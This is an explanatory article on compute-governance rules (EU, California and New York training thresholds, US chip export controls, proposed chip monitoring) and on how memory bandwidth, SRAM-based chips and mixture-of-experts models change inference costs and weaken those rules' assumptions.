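# How new memory and chip designs affect compute thresholds and AI chip monitoring

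## What compute thresholds and chip monitoring measure

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, which includes the chips, memory and data centres needed to build and run AI systems. The European Union and California place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of arithmetic to train, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The United States requires licences to export chips above a set performance level. Researchers have also proposed ways to track chips after sale, and cloud companies already hold some of the necessary records in their billing systems.

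Governments wrote most of these rules between 2022 and 2026 with one kind of machine in mind, a large cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs are chips that do many calculations in parallel, and each one in such a cluster has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it in the same package. HBM is stacked DRAM, a dense and comparatively slow type of memory. Other designs now compete with that arrangement. Some put much more memory on the processor chip itself or stack it directly above or below the chip, some do the arithmetic inside the memory, and some fix a model's numbers permanently in silicon. Machines that fit on a desk can also hold larger models than they used to. How much these changes weaken each rule depends on what the rule counts.

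### Training, inference and precision

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. California's 2025 AI transparency law, SB 53, defines a weight much as engineers do. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines it as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs. This definition does not depend on whether the number is stored in a memory chip or in the wiring of a circuit.

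A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer then usually fine-tunes the model on narrower data and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some test. Inference means using the finished model to produce output. The weights stay fixed during inference, but the machine has to read them again for each new token.

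By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token and inference takes about two, counting only the weights the model uses for each token. Training a model that uses all of its 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes roughly 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Doubling the number of weights would raise the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The smaller model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate a token, so its users would have to generate about 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as many operations as training. A popular service can reach that number, and none of its customers' use would count towards any training threshold.

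Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. A 100-billion-weight model takes up 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits loses some accuracy, but the machine has a quarter as much data to store and move. Training thresholds count a 4-bit operation and a 16-bit operation equally, but the US export metric, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's operations per second by their bit length.

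Whether an operation counts toward a threshold can also depend on the kind of number it uses. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that integer operations use only whole numbers, while a floating-point number is an integer scaled by an exponent. For example, a machine might store 12.345 as 12345 × 10^-3. California and New York count both kinds of operation. The EU text mentions only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading, a training run that used only integer arithmetic would add nothing to the EU total.

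### Totals and rates

A FLOP is one floating-point operation. Total compute is counted in FLOP, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the compute used to produce a model to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, a chip's performance is the car's speed.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both quantities. Developers had to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A separate threshold covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would pass 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in just under twelve days. Real clusters achieve only a fraction of their theoretical peak, and at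 40 per cent, reaching 10^26 takes about a month. A cluster a tenth of the size would take ten times as long to reach the same total, and the resulting model would fall under the same reporting requirement.

A compute total measures how much computation went into a model, whichever machines did the work, while a rate measures how fast a machine can compute, even if it has never been used.

### Training-compute thresholds

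Suppose a company fills a hall with imported chips and trains a model there for three months. A training-compute threshold applies to the total number of arithmetic operations used in the training. A chip-performance threshold applied to each chip before it left the exporting country. Chip monitoring tracks whether the chips are still in the hall and what they are doing. Public discussion often groups all three under the name "compute limits", although they count different things and rely on different people to count them.

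Four legal texts have set the general training thresholds that matter here.

| Legal text | Trigger as written | Who carries the duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 floating-point operations, cumulative, in training | The model's provider | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
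| New York RAISE Act, as replaced by S. 8828 | Same as California | Same two tiers as California | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The developer, reporting to the federal government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider counts the operations and, under *Article 52*, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so a notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody has notified, and it publishes a list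 of the models in the class. Their providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

The compute threshold is a proxy for how advanced a model is. The European Commission explains in its guidance that legislators set it at 10^25 operations to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and it puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can amend the figure, and Article 51 lists increased hardware efficiency among the reasons for doing so. It can also designate models on other evidence. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters and the size of the training data, and they allow training compute to be estimated from cost, time or energy consumption. All three depend on the hardware.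 A more efficient chip performs the same 10^25 operations for less money and with less electricity, so an official who estimated compute from energy use by assuming the efficiency of an older cluster would get too low a figure.

California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's legislature then rewrote its RAISE Act to match, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. In both states, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, normally every three months, send the state a summary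 of any risk assessments of its internal use of such models. Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Neither statute requires the transparency report to include the operation count. An outsider can see that a developer considers itself covered, but learns little about the calculation behind that judgement. Ansari found that the EU Act and Executive Order 14110 also relied on developers' own figures, and found no independent technical means of checking them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

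Under an earlier New York State Senate text of New York's law, a model above 10^26 operations was covered only if its compute also cost more than $100 million at average US cloud prices. Cheaper hardware could therefore have taken a model out of the law's reach without any change to the model. The 2026 text dropped the cost test, so a fall in chip prices does not affect coverage.

All of these laws apply to whoever trained the model. Companies that only use, deploy or host models that others developed are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose trained weights the developer has released to the public. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it unchanged crosses no training threshold, however many machines they use.

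Executive Order 14110 has been revoked and now matters mainly as a precedent. Pistillo and colleagues call it the "first living example" of a compute threshold and cite section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 for its revocation. Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but the first citation is safer to rely on because it identifies a specific section.

### Chip-performance thresholds and chip monitoring

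US export rules classify chips by their specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. According to Ansari, the controls cover chips under two classification numbers, 3A090 and 4A090, and use performance thresholds to decide which chips belong there. The main threshold is on a rate, TPP, but a limit on the flow of data between a chip and its DRAM can also apply. The exporter determines from the design whether its chip is controlled and, if it is, needs a licence before shipping it to a restricted destination.

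The classification has no further role once the chips are delivered. The controls depend on someone being able to confirm who ends up with the chips, notice when a shipment goes on to a third country, and keep restricted buyers from renting the same computing power or pooling weaker chips. According to Ansari, the controls provide no way to do any of this.

Chip monitoring is meant to fill that gap, but in late 2026 it is more a set of proposals than law. Depending on the method, it would measure a chip's location, the hours a customer rents it, the electricity a building draws, or the operations the chip performs. The reporting party also varies. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, hardware types and network use for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, with the drawback that each provider sees only its own customers and nobody sees privately owned machines. Power meters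 can show that a large facility is busy, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

A meter on the chip itself would be the most direct method. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, already contains counters for operations and memory accesses. Nvidia's engineers built them for debugging, and firmware-level software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop. It would then take about four more years to spread through the world's stock of chips. A reading from any of these methods has no legal effect of its own, but it can serve as evidence for a regulator who doubts a developer's declared total or an export official who suspects diversion.

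### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., February 2024) is the best-known statement of the argument behind all three instruments. It argues that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. Governments could use chips to see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. The paper names four properties that make this feasible, and each depends on an assumption about hardware.

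They argue that compute is detectable because large-scale training and deployment often need thousands of specialised chips in one cluster, inside a large data centre that uses a lot of power. This premise is strong for frontier training. For deployment, it holds as long as governments are worried about large-scale use, since a service with millions of customers needs a data centre. Running a single copy of a model takes enough memory to hold the weights and enough bandwidth to read them at a tolerable speed, which does not necessarily require a building that anyone would notice.

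Compute is excludable because a supplier can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can take back a file once it has spread. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips. Exclusion therefore works only if these chips differ clearly from the processors in ordinary computers and the capabilities at issue require data-centre hardware.

Compute is said to be quantifiable because it can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the peak rate of each, the running time, and the share of the peak that the cluster achieves. Ten thousand chips at 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 per cent of peak for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the EU threshold. This calculation assumes digital chips that perform discrete operations at a known maximum rate, so it is hard to apply to a circuit that adds up electric currents, which has no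 obvious operation count. It also counts only arithmetic, even where a chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring and reporting have gone roughly as they expected, but Ansari's survey found that verification still depends on trusting the developer.

Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain. The 2024 paper identified bottlenecks in chip design, fabrication, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. This assumes that a competitive AI chip needs the newest manufacturing. An architecture that performed well on older production lines would give governments fewer places to intervene. Ansari already describes the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical as shrinking, and as lasting about as long as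 it would take to develop and deploy the missing verification technology.

Sastry and colleagues listed hardware progress among the things that could undermine compute governance, and recommended that policymakers periodically review which technologies are controlled. They also recommended exempting small-scale computing, to protect privacy and avoid burdening people who pose little risk. That exemption becomes harder to defend as the models that fit on small machines improve.

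## Why running a large model depends on memory speed

Training thresholds count total arithmetic operations, and the main export metric counts operations per second. But when a chip generates text, its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate in bytes per second at which data moves between memory and those units. A chip designer can therefore make a large model faster and cheaper to run by increasing memory bandwidth, without adding arithmetic capacity.

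### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the machine reads the whole input at once. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, say prefill is similar to training because both process many tokens in parallel. With a 2,000-token prompt, the machine can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to all 2,000 tokens.

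During decode for a single user, the machine has to move the weights from HBM to the arithmetic units again for every token, as *A3C3* (2026) notes, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and addition. An ordinary GPU cannot avoid this by keeping the weights on the processor chip, because the fast memory built into the chip, called SRAM, holds only a tiny part of a large model.

According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.

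### The roofline model

A computation's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it loads from memory. A processor's machine balance is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary processor that can do 10^12 operations per second and load 50 gigabytes per second, which gives it a balance of 20 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a computation that does fewer than 20 operations per byte, because the arithmetic units run out of data, while the speed of the arithmetic units is the limit above 20.

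The roofline model puts this into one formula, which *RooflineBench* (2026) uses to study models on small devices:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises until it reaches the chip's peak speed and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof.

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, shows where decode falls on that line. Lenovo Press lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second and a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Nvidia advertises twice that peak by assuming structural sparsity, in which the chip skips weights that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. For an ordinary model, the lower figure applies, and the machine balance is about 412 operations per byte.

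A dense model uses all its weights for every token. One with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits occupies 70 gigabytes, so it fits on one H200. To generate a token for one user, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes and does about 140 billion operations, or two per byte. Reading 70 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second takes 14.6 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 69 tokens per second. At that speed it performs 9.6 trillion operations per second, about 0.5 per cent of its peak.

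A chip with the H200's bandwidth but a hundredth of its arithmetic speed, and so a hundredth of its TPP, would generate this user's tokens just as quickly, but it would read the prompt much more slowly. A 2,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer each need about 2.8 × 10^14 operations. On the H200, the prompt would take at least 0.14 seconds and the answer at least 29 seconds. On the weaker chip, the prompt would take 14 seconds.

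Newer GPUs are less suited to decode because their arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern between the A100 and the newer H100, so a computation must do more arithmetic per byte read from memory to keep the H100 busy. Ma and Patterson also found that HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth.

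### Batching and the KV cache

A company with many customers can use most of the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means generating one token for each of many users in the same pass. The chip still reads the 70 gigabytes only once per pass, but it applies each weight to every user's current token. Batching two users raises the intensity to 4 operations per byte, and batching about 206 raises it to 412, where the H200's arithmetic units are fully busy. Each user would still receive up to 69 tokens per second, and the chip would produce about 14,100 in total.

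That calculation leaves out the users' own data. To work out the next token, a language model refers back to every earlier token in the conversation. It does so through two lists of numbers per token and layer, called keys and values, and the machine stores them so that it need not recompute them at each step. This store is the KV cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives its size for numbers stored at 16 bits:

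KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens of context × 2

The first 2 covers keys and values, and the last is the two bytes each number takes up. The heads are parallel units that each do part of the work of looking back at earlier tokens. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, a plausible layout for its size. Each token of context then takes up about 0.33 megabytes, and a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 2.6 gigabytes.

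After loading the weights, the H200 has 71 gigabytes left, enough for 27 such conversations or for 206 users with only about 1,050 tokens each. The chip has to read both the weights and the caches at every step, so the minimum time per step is their combined size divided by the memory bandwidth. With 27 users, it reads nearly 141 gigabytes per step. Each user gets about 34 tokens per second, and the chip uses roughly 7 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

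More memory would let the operator add users, but only up to a point. All users share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token. At 8,000 tokens of context, each additional token requires reading at least another 2.6 gigabytes. Even with unlimited memory capacity, one H200's bandwidth would cap its output at about 1,830 tokens per second, 13 per cent of what its arithmetic units could support. Storing the cache at 8 bits would double that cap.

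Ma and Patterson expect the pressure on memory to grow. Reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer, and all of it goes through decode and lengthens the cache. Users also supply longer documents. In response, operators already commonly run prefill and decode on different servers, which lets them choose hardware and batch sizes for each phase separately.

### Mixture-of-experts models

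Many developers now build models that use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer consist of many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 256 experts, according to Ma and Patterson. The mixture-of-experts design lets a developer enlarge a model with only a modest rise in training cost.

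An illustrative model might have 700 billion weights and use 35 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per weight, the machine would read 35 gigabytes to generate a token for one user, half as much as the dense model needed. The operator must still buy enough memory to store all 700 gigabytes, because the next token may use any of the experts. The weights alone would nearly fill five H200s, and the chips would have to exchange small messages during every step, which adds delay.

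Mixture-of-experts models save less reading when they serve many users at once. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so the machines read nearly all 700 gigabytes per step, while each expert processes only a twentieth of the batch. On this simplified account, which ignores the KV cache, filling the H200s' arithmetic units would take about 4,100 simultaneous users instead of 206. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit big providers, which can gather thousands of simultaneous users, and also single users, who need only a machine with plenty of memory and moderate bandwidth. A home computer can supply those more easily than it can supply data-centre arithmetic.

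Price data fit the first case. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models by the cost of running them on a test of difficult science questions. Mixture-of-experts models were the best value at moderate and high scores, while dense models were the best value at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their design.

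### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of generating text follows from the hourly cost of the machine and the number of tokens it produces:

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Suppose an H200 costs $3 an hour. Running the dense model at the theoretical maximum speeds calculated above would then cost the following.

| Use of one H200 | Tokens per second, whole chip | Share of peak arithmetic | Cost per million tokens |
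|---|---|---|---|
| One user, short context | 69 | 0.5% | $12.15 |
| 27 users, 8,000 tokens of context each | 920 | about 7% | $0.91 |
| 206 users, ignoring the KV cache | 14,100 | 100% | $0.06 |

Every row uses the same chip and model, yet the cost varies about 200-fold. In the first two rows, doubling the bandwidth at the same hourly price would halve the cost, while doubling the arithmetic rate would not affect it.

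The gap between reading and writing also appears in commercial prices, but it is smaller. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists the charges for the AI models used to prepare the paper.

*PCF All The Way Down* lists prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Output costs five times as much as input for both models. Input that the provider has already processed and cached costs a twentieth of the normal input price for Opus 5.5 and a tenth for Astra, because the machine can skip the prefill. OpenAI also charges more per token when the context is long, as expected from the KV cache arithmetic. List prices include profit margins, so these ratios are only a rough guide to costs.

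Decode can account for much of the cost of running a model even when the output is short. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined the cost of using AI agents to fix software, based on the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Output made up about 3 per cent of the tokens but at least half of the spending.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell. They calculated the cost of running each whole test from archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and the number of tokens each model used. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, the test of science questions, and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their estimate for software engineering was 4.7, but it rests on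 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

These declines apply to a level of performance that has already been achieved. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and produced longer reasoning.

Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, earlier found that token prices at fixed performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Its 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman puts the fall at a factor of about 13 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that list prices per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by only about 40 per cent a year.

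| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | Data to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5 to 10 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Reaching a given score by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | About 13 times |
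| Zhu | Average list price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.4) |

The studies disagree partly because they track different things. The first three follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu follows the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above each of two capability levels, and their prices fell by only about 37 and 57 per cent a year.

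The period matters too. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The choice of score also has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall for the highest band of science scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman's figures show prices dropping by 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* suggests this may be because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive, though the study did not test this.

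Zhu's result does not refute the faster estimates, because it concerns tokens, and a newer model may need more or fewer of them to finish the same task. Zhu's revised paper withdraws an earlier finding about the price per completed task because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. For a regulator who wants to know how soon a given capability will become cheap, the price of the cheapest adequate model is the better guide. The evidence favours a severalfold fall in that price each year, with wide uncertainty.

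### How much of the fall came from hardware

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes of the price decline. They reason that anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to cost. On the science test, the price for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. They divide this by about 1.4 for cheaper hardware and attribute the remaining factor of 3.2 to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. The price for all models fell slightly faster, 5.3-fold a year, and they attribute the extra factor of about 1.15 to competition. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for roughly a fifth of the total decline. On the mathematics problems, the same method attributes a factor of about 2.5 to competition, so the split depends heavily on the benchmark.

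The hardware factor is the least secure part of this calculation because it comes from an outside estimate of GPU trends. The calculation treats that estimate as a 30 per cent annual fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1.43. But the title of the cited Epoch AI page describes a 30 per cent improvement in performance per dollar, which would give 1.3 and raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 1.3 when it restates the result. The algorithmic factor also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including poor-value ones, the price on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the margin of error is wide enough that the price may have risen.

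Zhu does not separate hardware from algorithms, but finds that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 per cent a year. If hardware costs fell by 23 to 30 per cent a year, as the two readings of the GPU trend imply, providers passed little of the saving to customers of existing models.

A general GPU trend may also measure decode costs poorly. If "performance" in that trend means arithmetic speed, the trend overstates the improvement for a task that depends on bandwidth. If a provider cut its prices by moving to a chip with much faster memory, the method would attribute most of the saving to algorithms, because it subtracts only the average GPU trend. The measured factor of 1.3 to 1.4 therefore reflects the gradual improvement of conventional GPUs, and a different memory design might save more.

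## Chips with the memory on or under the processor

Conventional AI accelerators move each weight sideways, from an HBM stack to the processor beside it. The stacks have to sit along the processor's edges, and a package has room for only about 8 to 16. d-Matrix, which sells competing chips, estimates that this limits the bandwidth of packages with HBM4, the newest generation, to about 20 terabytes per second (ServeTheHome, *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Other digital chips shorten the distance by storing the weights in SRAM on the processor, placing the arithmetic circuits among the memory cells, or stacking DRAM directly under the processor. These designs have more bandwidth but a smaller amount of fast memory per chip, so a large model needs more chips than it would with HBM.

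### Energy per bit

According to d-Matrix, moving one bit of data takes about 2.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) through HBM4, 0.3 to 0.4 through a vertical connection to DRAM, and 0.05 from SRAM on the same chip. Generating one token for one user with the dense 70-billion-weight model described earlier requires moving 70 gigabytes, or 5.6 × 10^11 bits. That takes about 1.3 joules through HBM4, 0.2 joules through the vertical connection, and 0.03 joules from SRAM.

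The saving on the electricity bill is small. At 1.3 joules per token, moving the weights for a million tokens uses about 0.37 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. Renting the H200 for a single user came to about $12 per million tokens. Heat matters more, because a package can remove only a limited amount. Moving 100 terabytes per second through HBM4 would produce about 1,920 watts of heat, even without any arithmetic. At 0.37 picojoules per bit, the same bandwidth would produce 296 watts, so a designer can raise the bandwidth much further before the package overheats.

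These comparisons come from a company with an interest in making HBM look inefficient, but AMD, which builds HBM accelerators, describes the same problem. Ralph Wittig of AMD Research said in slides published by Stanford (2026) that data movement uses up to 90 per cent of HBM's power, and most of that movement is horizontal.

### SRAM on the processor

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, or language processing unit, stores model weights in SRAM and has no HBM. The start-up Groq developed the underlying design, which Nvidia obtained in December 2025 through a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). Before the chip runs a model, a compiler schedules the clock cycle on which each piece of data will move, so the chip does not need the caches and prediction circuits that ordinary processors use to cope with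 unpredictable delays.

Nvidia lists 500 megabytes of SRAM per LPU chip (Tom's Hardware gives 512) and a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, about 31 times that of an H200. The LPU's peak of 1.23 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits is lower than the H200's, so its machine balance is about 8 operations per byte, compared with 412 for the H200. Decode for one user takes two operations per byte, so it can occupy about a quarter of the LPU's arithmetic units, and the LPU does not need large batches to keep them busy.

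The main weakness of SRAM is its limited capacity. An SRAM cell uses six transistors to hold a bit, while a DRAM cell stores it as a charge on a tiny capacitor and takes up about a tenth of the area. Newer manufacturing processes no longer add much capacity. d-Matrix's chief executive, Sid Sheth, told ITmedia that he does not expect SRAM capacity to grow as chipmakers move from 6-nanometre to 4- and 2-nanometre processes.

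A full rack of the new chips, Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, contains 256 LPUs with a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM and a combined bandwidth of about 40,000 terabytes per second. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits. Storing it in SRAM would take 2,000 LPUs, or just under eight racks, while four of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 each, could hold it. The KV cache needs additional space. With the 70-billion-weight model's layout, one conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes, or another 66 LPUs. Each LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of DDR5, a common form of DRAM, but weights stored there lose the speed advantage of SRAM.

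The best evidence of the LPU's speed comes from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI services. It measured 3,431 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense open-weight model with 31 billion weights, using a context of 100,000 tokens. The next-fastest public service produced 870. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) report on the Groq rack, the test used a private service that handled one request at a time, while the competing services shared their hardware among customers. The fourfold lead therefore overstates the difference a paying customer would notice. Nvidia also showed a figure that it described as self-reported, 10,996 tokens per second on the same model.

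Gemma's weights fill about 62 LPUs at 8 bits. Each LPU can read its entire SRAM in 3.3 microseconds, so reading the weights would take that long per token if all 62 worked at once, and about 0.2 milliseconds if they worked one after another. The measured time was 0.29 milliseconds per token. This calculation ignores the KV cache and the time to pass data between chips, but it shows why a rack's combined bandwidth is a poor guide to its speed. A model's layers run in sequence, so extra chips speed up a token only if they can split the work within a layer, which adds communication.

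Cerebras reduces that communication by making a much larger chip. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras keeps most of the wafer as a single processor, and data crosses it on wires in the silicon. The company's specifications for its WSE-3 processor list 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth. Storing a trillion 8-bit weights would still take 23 of these wafers, each with its own power and cooling equipment.

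In November 2024, Artificial Analysis independently verified that Cerebras hardware ran Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) report on d-Matrix. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model 13 times the size of Gemma 4 31B, and at 8 bits its weights alone would fill ten wafers. SRAM hardware can therefore run a very large model quickly when the operator has enough of it.

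Olix, a British start-up, plans to connect SRAM chips across a rack with light instead of electrical signals. FrenchWeb's *OLIX, FRACTILE, ETCHED* reports that the company expects to finish its first chip design by the end of 2026 and deliver systems in 2027.

### Splitting a model between GPUs and LPUs

Nvidia (2026) announced on 24 August that the Groq 3 LPX was in full production and named the cloud company Nebius as its first adopter. Nvidia sells the LPX as an extension of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Together, those GPUs have about 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, more than 160 times the SRAM in an LPX rack.

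The simplest split would have GPUs handle prefill and LPUs handle decode. Nvidia's blog instead describes Rubin GPUs and LPUs as jointly computing every layer. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) explains how this works for a mixture-of-experts model. The GPUs store the KV cache and compute attention, the part of each layer that uses information from earlier tokens. They then send intermediate results to the LPUs, which apply the expert weights and send the output back.

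With this arrangement, the LPUs don't have to store the KV cache, but they still have to hold the experts, which make up most of the weights in a large mixture-of-experts model. Keeping all the experts of a trillion-weight model in SRAM at 8 bits would therefore take several LPX racks. Storing them at 4 bits would halve the number of racks, but Nvidia plans to add its own 4-bit format only in a later chip, the LP35. Nvidia did not say in its Hot Chips presentation how the rack performs on models of this size, according to Tom's Hardware.

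Splitting the layers also adds delay. In DeepSeek-V3, the data for each token would cross between the two groups of chips 116 times, twice for each mixture-of-experts layer. Hadidi estimates a delay of about 4 microseconds per hop on a data-centre network. At one hop per crossing, this would add 0.46 milliseconds per token and limit one user to about 2,200 tokens per second, even if the arithmetic took no time. A faster link would raise that limit, and Nvidia describes the delay on its link as close to zero.

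Hadidi modelled whether the split is worth this trouble by comparing systems that separate only prefill from decode with systems that also separate attention from the experts. He covered four directions that future models might take and four classes of accelerator. For each system, he calculated how many requests per kilowatt it could serve within set response times. He counted a difference as robust only if it was larger than 9 per cent and held across the full range of hardware specifications he tested. The extra split had no robust advantage, and most of his central estimates favoured not splitting decode.

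This is a simulation, and Hadidi worked at d-Matrix for part of the time he was writing it, although he wrote it independently. He also notes that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, reports using the same kind of split in production on nearly 10,000 GPUs, so the method works at scale. Nvidia claims that adding the LPX gives up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models, but this is a projection, and it compares the combined system with the previous generation of GPUs. The evidence so far supports using the LPU to give individual users very fast answers, but it does not establish that the LPU makes large models cheaper to run.

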